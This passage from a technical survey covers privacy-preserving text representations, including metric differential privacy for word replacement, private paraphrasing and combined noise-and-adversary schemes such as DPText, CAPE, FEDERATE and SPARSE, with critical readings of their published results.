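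The distances between words vary a lot from one set of word vectors to another. In *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured 5,000 random words and found an average distance to the nearest neighbour of 1.5 in Word2Vec and 5.8 in 300-dimensional GloVe. At ε = 10, the bound for two words at these distances is therefore e^15 in Word2Vec and e^58 in GloVe, whereas under local differential privacy it is e^10 for every pair of words, however unrelated. A metric guarantee implies a local one with budget εD, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs, but εD is usually enormous.

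### Replacing one word

The standard mechanism comes from Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*. It replaces a word w with another in five steps.

1. Look up the word's vector, φ(w), a list of m numbers, in a public table such as GloVe.
2. Draw m numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives a random direction of length 1.
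3. Draw a length r from the Gamma distribution with shape m and scale 1/ε, which has mean m/ε and standard deviation √m/ε.
4. Multiply the direction by r and add the result to φ(w).
5. Output the vocabulary word whose vector is nearest.

Steps 2 and 3 produce noise whose density at a point z is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the Euclidean length of z. This length follows a Gamma distribution because the points at distance r from the centre form a shell whose size grows as r^(m−1), so the density of the length is proportional to r^(m−1) e^(−εr).

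The proof of privacy needs only the triangle inequality. For any point z and any two words w and w′,

e^(−ε‖z − φ(w)‖) ≤ e^(ε‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖) × e^(−ε‖z − φ(w′)‖).

The mechanism outputs a word whenever the noisy vector lands in the region closest to that word. Adding up both sides over that region gives the definition, with d as the distance between the two words' vectors. The mechanism treats each word in a text independently, so the ratios multiply, and the distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between the words at each position.

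Feyisetan and colleagues designed the guarantee for users who each submit a single word. They write that their ε is in general not comparable with that of local differential privacy, and suggest choosing it by simulation. They ran the mechanism 1,000 times on each word and counted how often the word came back unchanged and how many different replacements appeared. At ε = 5, with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, every word came back unchanged at most 500 times and had at least 300 different replacements.

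### Why words come back unchanged

With 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 20, the word nearest to the noisy vector is nearly always the original word, even though the noise has an average length of 300/20 = 15 and the nearest other word is only 5.8 away from the original.

The reason is geometric. Let η be the noise and x the vector of another word. The noisy vector stays closer to the original vector, φ(w), as long as

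‖η‖² < ‖η − (x − φ(w))‖².

Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling leaves the condition that the part of η along the line from φ(w) to x must be shorter than half the distance between them. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given line, so that part is small. Asghar and colleagues prove that its standard deviation is √(m + 1)/ε, which is 0.87 here. Half the distance to the nearest word is 2.9, more than three standard deviations.

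The table applies this to an average word at several privacy budgets. The last two columns use a normal approximation for the component of the noise along a line, which is very nearly exact in 300 dimensions.

| ε | Average noise length | Standard deviation along one line | Chance that the nearest neighbour beats the original word | Chance that the nearest neighbour beats the 101st |
|---|---|---|---|---|
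| 5 | 60 | 3.47 | 20% | 61% |
| 10 | 30 | 1.73 | 4.8% | 72% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.04% | 87% |

At ε = 10, the noisy vector is rarely closer to the original word's nearest neighbour than to the original word, but with 400,000 words in the vocabulary, it is often closer to some other word. The word returned is then seldom a close neighbour, because the nearest neighbour is only slightly more likely to be chosen than the 101st, and thousands of words lie further out. Asghar and colleagues found that across the whole range of ε, the mechanism returned either the original word or an unrelated one, and hardly ever one of the hundred nearest. They compare the original word to Hawaii, because words in high dimensions are similarly isolated. If we add noise to the location of someone in Hawaii and report the nearest state, the noisy point usually falls in the ocean and the nearest state is still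 Hawaii.

As an example, they ran a short medical note about a patient called Maria Gonzalez through the mechanism at ε = 10 with 100-dimensional vectors. "Depression" became "evanston" and "riverside" became "bottomland", but "maria", "patient", "diagnosed" and "she" came through unchanged, so a reader can still tell the patient's gender.

Adding dimensions leaves the original word about as likely to survive the noise, but it makes the replacements more random. Between the 25-dimensional and 200-dimensional versions of GloVe trained on tweets, half the distance to the nearest word grows 2.5 times, almost as much as the noise along any one line, which grows 2.8 times. The gap that favours the nearest neighbour over the second nearest grows only 1.7 times, so close neighbours lose more of their advantage.

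Asghar and colleagues propose a sixth step that picks at random among the output word's neighbours, favouring those ranked closest to it. This step uses only the mechanism's output, so the privacy guarantee still holds. It makes near-synonyms much more common, though the strength of the preference for close neighbours needs tuning for each vocabulary.

### A missing step in the 2022 preprint

Plant and colleagues used this mechanism with ε = 20 in their comparison, but the steps printed in their preprint leave out the division in step 2. The printed steps are to draw a normal vector, draw a Gamma length and multiply the two. A normal vector of m numbers already has a length of about √m, so the noise would be about √m times too long. For vectors of 768 numbers, the size BERT uses, the average noise length would rise from 38 to about 1,060. The correct mechanism would add that much noise at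 ε = 0.7.

The proof above also fails for the printed version. The printed noise density is infinite at zero, so a noisy vector that fell exactly on a word's own vector would be infinitely more likely to have come from that word than from any other. No ε therefore bounds the likelihood ratio for noisy vectors. Some ε does bound it for the mechanism's final output, which is a word from a finite vocabulary, but the proof does not give its value. Noise close to zero essentially never occurs, so in practice the printed version hides far more than the intended one, but also destroys far more useful information. It is unclear whether the code has the same omission.

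### What word replacement leaves in place

Metric differential privacy hides which of several similar words an author chose, but gender shows up in differences between whole texts, where the word distances add up. Suppose two 52-word reviews differ in every position by the average nearest-neighbour distance of 5.8. At ε = 1 with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, the bound on their likelihood ratio is e^301, which is too large to limit how well an attacker could tell them apart. Most pairs of reviews are further apart, so their bounds are even looser.

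The mechanism also adds the same noise to "excellent" as to "wife", so it cannot hide the words that reveal the author without also distorting those that predict the rating. If the noise is light enough to preserve a review's topic, it also preserves any information the topic gives about the author.

Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, set out what survives even when the words change:

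- **Length.** The output has as many words as the input. A four-word text can never produce a five-word output, so the guarantee covers only pairs of texts of equal length.
- **Word order and sentence structure.** An author who writes long sentences with many subordinate clauses still does so afterwards. Earlier work that Mattern and colleagues cite identified authors from syntax alone.

They also argue that the metric conceals how the privacy budget grows with length. "Today I feel great" and "I feel great today" differ only in where the author puts the time, and the same is true if both go on to mention getting a coffee. But in the longer pair, more positions hold different words, so the distance is larger and the guarantee weaker, even though the stated ε is the same.

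Word-by-word replacement also damages grammar. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the mechanism replaced 17.3% of words with a word of a different part of speech at ε = 8, and 7.8% at ε = 10.

### Static and adaptive attackers

A device can send either the altered text or an embedding of it. The embedding contains no information that the altered text lacks, so if a strong enough attacker fails on the text, it will also fail on the embedding. Tests of word replacement therefore usually attack the text.

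A static attacker trains on original texts and tries to classify altered ones. An adaptive attacker knows the mechanism and trains on texts it has altered the same way, as a real eavesdropper could.

In the first tests of the mechanism, Feyisetan and colleagues used an auditor, a classifier that guesses whether a user's search queries were used to train a model. They scored it by how well it ranked true cases above false ones, where 0.5 is chance. The auditor scored 0.04 at ε = 12 and 0.36 at ε = 23, and they considered both scores better for privacy than chance. But an attacker who reversed the ranking would score 0.96 at ε = 12, and an attacker trained on altered queries might well have learned to do this.

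Mattern and colleagues used BERT for both kinds of attacker and trained them to identify which of ten prolific IMDb reviewers wrote a film review. The sentiment classifier in the table was also trained on altered texts. The scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Text | Static author attacker | Adaptive author attacker | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
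| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Words replaced, ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Words replaced, ε = 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Words replaced, ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Words replaced, ε = 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

At ε = 10 the static attacker seems close to defeated, but the adaptive attacker lost only 8% of its original score, while the sentiment classifier lost 27%. The difference was smaller on Yelp reviews, where the adaptive attacker lost 22% and the classifier 33%. Identifying which of ten people wrote a review, given about a thousand reviews from each, is easier than guessing a stranger's gender, so these figures are better evidence of the gap between the two attackers than of demographic leakage.

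A newer study, *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026), directly tested whether attackers could infer gender. It gave every document in a dataset the same total budget and compared 30 ways of splitting the text and distributing the budget. The study applied Feyisetan's mechanism to 10,000 American Trustpilot reviews labelled by gender and 10,000 Yelp reviews by ten authors. The table gives F1 scores (%) for an even split of the budget, averaged over five ways of dividing the text into words and phrases. The attackers and the sentiment classifier were all DeBERTa models.

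| Data and private attribute | Total ε | ε per word | Sentiment | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, gender | No noise | – | 98.2 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| | 260 | 5 | 96.4 | 65.1 | 65.5 |
| | 52 | 1 | 84.4 | 49.0 | 57.8 |
| | 5.2 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 44.2 | 56.7 |
| Yelp, author | No noise | – | 87.8 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| | 935 | 5 | 84.4 | 72.8 | 88.8 |
| | 187 | 1 | 49.7 | 30.8 | 81.4 |
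| | 18.7 | 0.1 | 48.1 | 14.6 | 77.5 |

On Trustpilot, the mechanism gives some protection. At a total budget of 260, the gender attacker's score drops by nearly seven points and the sentiment classifier's by less than two. Lowering the budget further reduces the adaptive attacker's score to about 57, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing if the genders were balanced, but sentiment drops by twenty points.

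The Yelp results are much worse. At the strictest privacy budget, the sentiment F1 was 48.1 in every run, which almost certainly means the classifier gave every input the same label. The adaptive attacker still identified the author with an F1 of 77.5.

The attacker cannot have learned much from the replaced words. At ε = 0.1 per word in 300 dimensions, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation of about 170, while half the distance to the nearest word is below 3 in every public set of vectors that Asghar and colleagues measured. Unless the vectors in this study are spread far more widely, the replacements are close to random. The remaining signal probably comes from the parts of the text that the procedure does not change. Meisenbacher and colleagues did not alter stopwords (very common words such as "the", "my" and "they"), and their sample outputs keep the original punctuation.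 The stated privacy budgets do not cover stopwords or punctuation. Pronoun choice, punctuation and length were enough to identify a reviewer, and pronouns can also hint at gender.

How the privacy budget is divided among words also matters. Dividing it based on YAKE, a keyword-scoring tool, raised sentiment F1 on Trustpilot from 77.9 to 89.9 at the same total budget of 5.2, while the adaptive attacker gained only about two points. One drawback was that 9.2% of names and other identifiers survived intact, compared with 1.9% under an even split.

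### Rewriting the whole text

Mattern and colleagues proposed having a language model paraphrase the text, which can change its length and syntax. The privacy comes from the way the model picks each word. It gives every word in its vocabulary a score u and samples the next word with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where T is the temperature. If all scores lie within a range of width Δ, a different input text can change e^(u/T) by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). The sum that turns these values into probabilities can change by the same factor, so no word's probability changes by more than e^(2Δ/T). Each word therefore satisfies local differential privacy with

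ε = 2Δ/T,

and a paraphrase of n words has a total budget of nε. This is the ordinary local guarantee, without a metric.

Their paraphraser, a fine-tuned GPT-2, did better against the adaptive attacker than word replacement did. With the paraphraser at a stated ε of 0.1 per word, the attacker scored 0.63 on IMDb and the sentiment classifier scored 0.42. With word replacement at ε = 6, the scores were 0.58 and 0.22.

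The stated budgets can't be right, however. Mattern and colleagues restrict the scores to between 0 and 1 and set ε = 1/T, so ε = 0.05 means a temperature of 20. No word can then be more than e^(1/20) = 1.05 times as likely as any other, and with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, the output would be gibberish. Yet the paraphrases were more fluent than the original reviews, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of 37 compared with 44.5. The scores must have been unbounded, or the model must have sampled from a shortlist of likely words. Either would break the stated guarantee, so the results are evidence for paraphrasing but not for differential privacy.

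Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024), in *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, separated the two effects. They used DP-Prompt, a 2023 method that asks a language model, in this case Flan-T5, to paraphrase a text and samples in the same way. One version clipped the scores to a fixed range, as the guarantee requires. Another had no guarantee and sampled from the k most likely words. The attackers predicted gender and one of five age groups from 14,259 blog posts. The table gives their F1 scores in per cent, with the static attacker first, and the similarity of the rewritten texts to the originals, where 1 is identical.

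| Rewriting | Gender: static / adaptive | Age: static / adaptive | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 37.6 | 1.00 |
| ε = 25 per word | 41.9 / 38.8 | 19.1 / 12.2 | 0.59 |
| ε = 50 | 55.7 / 54.1 | 28.6 / 29.1 | 0.60 |
| ε = 100 | 67.8 / 61.9 | 38.3 / 38.9 | 0.81 |
| ε = 250 | 65.9 / 62.2 | 38.4 / 39.0 | 0.83 |
| No guarantee, k = 50 | 55.6 / 60.6 | 32.2 / 33.5 | 0.71 |
| No guarantee, k = 3 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 35.6 / 36.2 | 0.79 |

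At ε = 100 and above, rewriting hid almost nothing. Compared with their results on the original posts, the static attacker recovered gender equally well and the age attackers did slightly better. The static attacker also beat the adaptive one on gender at these budgets, perhaps because the rewritten posts were so close to the originals that training on clean data worked better. A tester therefore needs to run both attackers and report the higher score.

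The better gender attacker scored 55.7 at ε = 50 and 60.6 on plain paraphrases with k = 50, but the plain paraphrases stayed closer to the original meaning. An ε of 50 per word gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, since the total for a hundred-word post is 5,000. With the scores clipped to a range of 26.71, ε = 50 corresponds to a temperature of 1.07, which is close to the model's ordinary sampling.

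Both attackers appear to make constant predictions only at ε = 25. Their adaptive scores at that setting, 38.8 and 12.2, recur exactly in a third set of runs without clipping, which would happen if the attackers had stopped using the text. At ε = 25, the temperature was 2.1 and the rewritten posts had a perplexity of 8,770, compared with 41 for the originals.

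## Combining noise with an adversary

Combined schemes add noise to the embedding and also train against an adversary. The noise is meant to protect against unforeseen attackers, while the adversarial training removes the specified attribute and keeps the main task from relying on it.

### When the two can help each other

The corrected Laplace mechanism scales each embedding to a total length of 1 and adds noise of scale 2/ε to every number. Suppose an encoder spends a share s of that length on gender, with one coordinate at +s for women and −s for men. An attacker who reads the sign of the noisy coordinate is right with probability

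1 − ½ e^(−sε/2).

The table gives this accuracy in per cent.

| Share of the length spent on gender | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10 | ε = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.2 | 95.9 | over 99.99 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 81.6 | over 99.99 |
| 5% | 50.1 | 61.1 | over 99.99 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 52.4 | 99.7 |

At ε = 0.1 the noise hides gender whatever the encoder does, leaving the adversary nothing to remove, but it hides the rating just as well. At ε = 1,000 even a gender signal occupying 1% of the embedding's length reveals the author's gender, so the adversary would have to remove nearly every trace. Between these values the two methods can complement each other, because the co-trained attacker easily finds a strong gender coordinate and so provides a useful gradient, while the noise best hides traces too faint for that attacker to find. For example, if the adversary cuts gender's share of the length from 20% to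 1% at ε = 10, the attacker's accuracy falls from 81.6% to 52.4%, and a binary rating that occupies 80% of the length is still recovered correctly 99.1% of the time.

Real encoders can also spread information about gender across many weakly predictive coordinates, which an attacker can combine. The calculation still shows why the choice of privacy budget largely determines whether a combined scheme can work.

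### DPText: an adversary that controls the noise level

*I Am Not What I Write* (Beigi, Shu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DPText, the earliest of the three main schemes. The scheme assumes a trusted publisher, such as a social network, that holds users' texts and releases only embeddings to outside companies.

1. It trains an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a text into 64 numbers and rebuilds the text from them. The encoder does not change after this step. Each of the 64 numbers lies between −1 and 1.
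2. It adds Laplace noise of scale 128/ε to every number, because two such vectors can differ by 2 in each of 64 places.
3. It trains a main classifier on the noisy vectors and adjusts ε to lower that classifier's loss.
4. It trains one attacker per private attribute on the same vectors and adjusts ε to raise the attackers' loss.
5. It resets ε to 0.1 whenever training pushes it higher, and repeats from step 2.

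With λ as the adversarial weight, training looks for a solution to

min over θ_m and ε, max over θ_a, of L_main − λ L_att, with ε ≤ 0.1.

The encoder's weights do not appear in this expression. The main classifier and the attackers therefore compete over a single number, the noise level, which affects every coordinate equally. DPText cannot remove gender and keep sentiment, as gradient reversal tries to do. It can only add more noise or less. (The printed update rule subtracts a fixed fraction of ε at every step, whatever the losses are, though this may be a slip.)

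Beigi and colleagues report that, on Trustpilot reviews, DPText lowered the gender attacker's F1 from 0.530 to 0.391, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 73.2%. These scores come from attackers that took part in training and were weak even without a defense. The reviews were split equally among five locations, so random guessing would score an F1 of about 0.20 on location, but the attacker scored 0.154 on undefended embeddings.

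The results on a second task, part-of-speech tagging, are too good for the noise described. Accuracy rose from 89.1% without a defence to 92.6% with DPText. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 1,280, and by the information limit used above for DPNR, a vector of 64 numbers with this much noise can convey at most 0.00002 nats. If a quarter of all words share the most common tag, 92.6% accuracy requires about 1 nat per word. Either the tagger also received clean text, or the noise was not what the paper describes.

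### Why DPText's guarantee fails

Suspicion about such results led to a formal refutation by Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*. The error lies in how DPText draws its noise. To make ε trainable, the scheme draws a uniform random number r and converts it into noise with a formula that contains ε, so that gradients can pass through:

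noise = −(Δ/ε) × sgn(r) × ln(1 − 2|r|).

Here Δ is the sensitivity and sgn(r) is the sign of r. This formula gives Laplace noise if r lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Beigi and colleagues drew r between 0 and 1, which suits a different version of the formula. In their range, the noise is always positive when r is below 0.5, and when r is above 0.5 the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, for which standard software returns an undefined value.

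One example shows that noise that is always positive cannot satisfy ε-differential privacy. If the input is either 0 or 1, an observer who sees the output 0.1 knows that the input was 0, because positive noise can raise 0 to 0.1 but can only move 1 further up. The ratio of the probabilities of that output under the two inputs is therefore infinite, and no finite ε bounds it.

How much privacy users lose depends on how the software handled the undefined values, and the code is not public. Habernal considers two likely repairs. If the program replaced undefined values with zero, about half the coordinates of every embedding were released without noise. An attacker could easily identify them, since they lie between −1 and 1 while the noise on the others averages 1,280. This would also explain the high tagging accuracy. If the program instead discarded undefined values and drew again, the privacy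 loss is much smaller. At most 1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5% of outputs would then reveal with certainty which of two texts produced them, and the best attacker choosing between two equally likely texts would be right at most 54.8% of the time, compared with at most 52.5% under a valid guarantee at ε = 0.1.

Habernal also devised a test for catching such errors in code. The tester feeds the mechanism a vector of zeros or a vector of ones, rounds every noisy number to 0 or 1, and takes a majority vote to guess which vector went in. Repeating this 10 million times for each vector gives a measured privacy loss, which must not exceed ε. The ordinary Laplace mechanism passed for vectors of 1 to 128 numbers. The text-rewriting system ADePT, whose noise does not match its sensitivity, had a loss of 0.195 at a stated ε of 0.1 with vectors of only two numbers, and the loss grew with longer vectors. DPText's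 loss was infinite at every length. Passing the test does not prove that a mechanism is private, because a better attack might succeed where the majority vote fails.

DPText's proof would have a gap even if the sampling were correct. The proof treats ε as a constant, but training set ε using the texts, so the noise level depends on the private data. The refutation covers four publications that share the formula, including a 2021 version of DPText for BERT and a patent application.

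### CAPE: gradient reversal on top of noise

Plant and colleagues built Context-Aware Private Embeddings (CAPE) from BERT, the Laplace mechanism and gradient reversal. In the corrected version, each training step has three parts.

1. BERT reads the review, and the scheme averages its output over all word-pieces to get one vector.
2. The scheme applies the corrected Laplace mechanism to that vector.
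3. A main classifier and an attacker both train on the result, and the attacker's gradient reverses on its way back.

The experiments used 50,000 British Trustpilot reviews. The attacker predicted gender, one of five regions, or one of six age ranges. The table gives the published results at ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, averaged over four runs. "Noise" means CAPE without the attacker, and "adversary" means CAPE without the noise.

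| Attribute | Defence | Rating: accuracy / F1 | Attacker: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | None | 0.818 / 0.776 | 0.853 / 0.785 |
| | Adversary | 0.817 / 0.762 | 0.846 / 0.783 |
| | Noise | 0.744 / 0.635 | 0.852 / 0.783 |
| | CAPE | 0.746 / 0.637 | 0.844 / 0.780 |
| Gender | None | 0.820 / 0.772 | 0.659 / 0.762 |
| | Adversary | 0.818 / 0.772 | 0.632 / 0.752 |
| | Noise | 0.744 / 0.635 | 0.605 / 0.754 |
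| | CAPE | 0.746 / 0.637 | 0.603 / 0.751 |
| Age | None | 0.816 / 0.773 | 0.234 / 0.210 |
| | Adversary | 0.824 / 0.779 | 0.188 / 0.098 |
| | Noise | 0.744 / 0.635 | 0.179 / 0.054 |
| | CAPE | 0.746 / 0.637 | 0.177 / 0.053 |

Plant and colleagues conclude that CAPE protects every attribute better than either method alone. But the rating scores for noise alone match those of a constant predictor, as noted earlier, and so do CAPE's. Putting CAPE's accuracy of 0.746 into the same formula, F1 = 2p²/(1 + p), gives exactly its F1 of 0.637. Its embeddings were therefore almost certainly useless for predicting ratings.

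The location attacker predicted the same class for every input even before any defence was applied. A constant predictor with its accuracy of 0.853 has an F1 of 0.785, exactly the published score. The attacker therefore extracted nothing about location from undefended embeddings, and a lower score after a defence is not evidence of protection. The F1 scores of the age attackers in the noisy runs also match those of constant predictors. The gender F1 seems to be the score for the more common gender alone, for which a constant predictor with accuracy p gets 2p/(1 + p). An accuracy of 0.605 gives 0.754, again the published figure.

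With noise alone, no attacker did better than a constant guess. For gender, the privacy guarantee requires this because ε is below the threshold derived earlier, here ln(0.605/0.395), or 0.43. Adding the adversary lowered attacker accuracy by a further 0.2 to 0.8 points, and these margins put CAPE first in the ranking. A second table in the same paper lists the setting ε = 0.1 and λ = 1 twice, once in the sweep over ε and once in the sweep over λ. The gender attacker's accuracy is 0.603 in one row and 0.584 in the other, a difference of 1.9 points, which is more than twice the largest gain that CAPE showed over noise alone.

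Only the runs with an adversary and no noise show a useful trade-off. They cut the gender leak from about 5.4 points to 2.7 and the age leak from 5.5 to 0.9 without making the rating less predictable. But these leak scores come from the co-trained attacker, and a newly trained one might recover more demographic information.

Raising λ at ε = 0.1 did not make the combination work. At λ = 1.5, the gender attacker's accuracy fell to 0.552, five points below a constant guess, and rating accuracy fell to 0.723, two points below one. As with DPNR, an attacker that does worse than a constant guess is weak evidence that the embedding is safer.

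### Looser budgets

In their 2022 preprint, Plant and colleagues tried larger values of ε on English reviews, with BERT embeddings and gender as the private attribute. They still used the uncorrected mechanism, so the third column below shows the stated budget multiplied by 768.

| Stated ε | Noise scale | Corrected ε | Gender attacker's F1, noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.68 | 0.375 |
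| 0.1 | 10 | 76.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 384 | 0.660 |
| 1 | 1 | 768 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3,840 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7,680 | 0.627 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 15,360 | 0.654 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 38,400 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 76,800 | 0.671 |

Up to ε = 0.1, the attacker makes the same prediction for every input. At 0.5 it scores 0.660, within the range of 0.646 to 0.685 that attackers of various sizes reached on undefended embeddings. The score does not rise gradually between these two values, and it dips at ε = 5 even though the noise there is ten times weaker than at 0.5. A smooth loss of information would not produce this pattern. At a stated ε of 0.1, the noisy vector could still convey up to 0.96 nats, more than enough to identify the author's gender, so the attacker may have failed there because it did not train properly rather than because it lacked information.

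With the adversary switched on, the attacker scored low at every budget. Rating F1 rose with ε, but λ above 1 lowered it, and it collapsed at the loosest budgets. Plant and colleagues infer that the adversary protects the attribute once the noise is too weak to help, so a combined scheme ensures a minimum of privacy at any budget, provided the attribute is labelled. The abstract of the 2025 journal version still recommends hybrid schemes, along with metric differential privacy, to recover the accuracy lost to local noise.

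The attacker in this sweep was the one used in training. At a stated ε of 100, the noise has scale 0.01, which is small next to values that range from 0 to 1, so the scheme is close to gradient reversal alone. Elazar and Goldberg found that a low score from a co-trained attacker is misleading in that setting. A newly trained attacker might well have recovered gender.

The position of the noise raises a further doubt. The preprint adds it between BERT's output and the first of two trainable layers, and describes its embeddings as coming from pretrained models without significant fine-tuning. If BERT's weights stayed fixed, the reversed gradient could change only the layers after the noise, so a device that sends the noisy BERT vector would send the same thing with or without the adversary. The attacker, which reads the output of the later layers, would score low even though an eavesdropper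 on the connection could learn just as much.

Plant and colleagues also repeated their attacker-size experiment against CAPE. Seventeen of the twenty attackers scored exactly 0.375. Two scored 0.294 and 0.293, which the preprint reports as a 56% drop from the undefended score, the largest in the experiment. But always guessing the rarer gender, whose share is 0.463, gives a weighted F1 of 2 × 0.463² / 1.463 = 0.293, so those two attackers had almost certainly settled on that answer instead of always guessing the more common gender.

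The argument for combining the two methods is that noise protects attributes the adversary was not trained on. One could test this by training against a gender attacker and then measuring how well a new attacker predicts age. Plant and colleagues list a test of this kind as future work.

### FEDERATE: noise after the trainable layers

FEDERATE, the scheme of Maheshwari and colleagues, uses the same ingredients as CAPE in a different arrangement. One training step runs as follows.

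1. A pretrained model encodes the text, and two or three trainable layers turn its output into the vector the device will send.
2. The scheme applies the corrected Laplace mechanism to that vector.
3. The attacker predicts the private attribute from the noisy vector and updates its own weights.
4. The main classifier predicts its label from the same noisy vector.
5. The main classifier and the trainable layers update on L_main − λ L_att.

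The gradients of both losses pass back through the noise to the layers that produce the vector, so the adversary can change what leaves the device. The privacy guarantee holds for any encoder, so adversarial training cannot weaken it. The guarantee covers the texts that users later send through the trained encoder, but not the labelled texts used for training, which must therefore be public.

| | DPText | CAPE | FEDERATE |
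|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ε | learned, at most 0.1 | 0.1 in the main results | 8 to 20 |
| Valid guarantee | no | yes, after the correction | yes |
| What the adversary can change | the noise level | layers after the noise, and BERT if its weights train | the layers before the noise |
| Attacker that scores the defence | co-trained | co-trained | fresh |

FEDERATE's privacy budgets fall in the middle range, where noise and adversarial training could complement each other. The formal privacy guarantee is almost meaningless there, so any protection depends on what the encoder learns.

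Maheshwari and colleagues tried ten values of ε together with fifteen values of λ, raising λ gradually during training on the schedule introduced by Ganin and Lempitsky. On tweets, the combination gave a more accurate main classifier and a less accurate newly trained attacker than noise alone at every ε. On biographies, the two methods performed about equally across the range of ε.

Part of the gain on tweets arises because race and sentiment are strongly linked in the training tweets but not in the test set, as in the experiments by Han and colleagues. A model that learns to use race as a clue to sentiment will do badly on the test set. The adversary discourages the model from learning this, which helps stabilize performance on the main task. The same benefit is unlikely when the attribute and the label are as strongly linked in use as in training.

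Noise may in turn help the adversary. Maheshwari and colleagues found that FEDERATE's trade-off between fairness and accuracy shifted smoothly as its settings changed, whereas that of adversarial training alone shifted erratically, and they infer that noise stabilises training. A plausible reason is that, without noise, an encoder can keep gender in patterns too small or intricate for the current adversary to detect. Noise obscures such patterns, so the encoder has to drop the information or keep it in a form the adversary can detect.

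Adding an adversary to the noise does not always help. Maheshwari and colleagues also tested the combination on two datasets without text, one of attributes describing photographs of faces and one of census records. The fresh attacker was more accurate against the combination than against noise alone, by about 6 points on the face data and about 2 points on the census data.

### SPARSE: aiming the noise

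*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes SPARSE, which uses a classifier to decide where to add noise. It works on existing embedding models without retraining them. The user first defines a concept to protect with a list of words, such as diseases or cities.

1. The scheme collects sentences that contain the listed words and makes a copy of each sentence with those words deleted.
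2. It embeds both sets and trains a small classifier to tell originals from copies. The classifier sees each embedding multiplied by a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each coordinate. A penalty on the number of coordinates in use pushes most of the mask to zero.
3. It rescales the mask so that its values average 1, draws noise that is equally strong in every direction, and multiplies the noise in each coordinate by the square root of that coordinate's mask value.
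4. It adds the result to the embedding.

A coordinate with a rescaled mask value of 4 receives twice the ordinary noise. The scheme adds 0.000001 to every mask value to keep the mathematics well defined, so a coordinate with a value of 0 still receives about a thousandth of the ordinary noise.

Unlike an adversary in gradient reversal, the classifier never changes the encoder. It finds the concept once, and the noise does the rest.

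Tsai and colleagues tested SPARSE against Vec2text and GEIA, which rebuild whole sentences from embeddings, and against MLC, a three-layer network that predicts which words a text contains. The table shows how often, in per cent, Vec2text recovered the protected words from GTR-base embeddings at ε = 10. The comparison method adds the same noise without a mask.

| Text and protected words | No defence | Equal noise | SPARSE |
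|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 sentence pairs, names and other entities | 60.1 | 22.3 | 19.3 |
| Clinical notes, sex | 88.4 | 43.4 | 28.5 |
| Clinical notes, age | 58.5 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| Clinical notes, disease | 70.4 | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| PII-300K, a set of texts with personal details, sex | 86.1 | 42.4 | 33.8 |

On STS12, where the main task is to judge how similar two sentences are, the score fell from 74.3 to 60.7 with equal noise and to 65.3 with SPARSE. The gains are real but modest, except for sex in the clinical notes. (The paper's prose describes the rival methods on STS12 as achieving "only a 22% reduction", but its table shows a reduction to 22%.)

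MLC, the simplest attacker, was the most robust to SPARSE. At ε = 5 on STS12, SPARSE cut MLC's success by 67% and Vec2text's by 93%, but MLC still recovered 17.6% of the protected words, compared with 4.3% for Vec2text. A defence that stops an elaborate attack on the full sentence may therefore still expose single facts.

The mask also misses some of the signal. When Tsai and colleagues gave the defender access to the attack model and used its gradients to place the noise, leakage on STS12 at ε = 10 fell from 19.3% to 12.0%. The penalty in step 2 is probably one cause. If two coordinates encode the same information, the classifier needs only one of them, so the penalty encourages the mask to drop the other, which then receives little noise. An eavesdropper who knew the mask could concentrate on the coordinates with little noise. The paper's white-box test does not cover this case, because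 only the defender has inside knowledge.

The formal guarantee is metric differential privacy under a distance that stretches the unprotected coordinates. Tsai and colleagues prove that it matches the ordinary Euclidean guarantee up to a factor of 1/√c, where c is the smallest value in the mask. Where the mask is zero, c is 0.000001 and the factor is 1,000, so ε = 10 can amount to 10,000 per unit of Euclidean distance.

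SPARSE protects words that appear in the text. The "sex" figures measure whether an attacker can recover a stated detail such as "male" from a clinical note. If an author's gender shows only through style or choice of topic, there is no such word to delete in step 1. One could instead train the mask to separate texts by women from texts by men, but the paper does not report that experiment.

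## The families compared on the same data

Three studies from 2020 to 2022 each compared adversarial training and noise on the same texts. On Trustpilot reviews, gradient reversal seemed to hide author demographics completely with almost no harm to the main task, while local noise damaged it. On tweets and biographies, noise did better, and gradient reversal left race as easy to predict as before. Noise also did better in the comparison on reviews, news and blogs.

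### Trustpilot reviews in five languages

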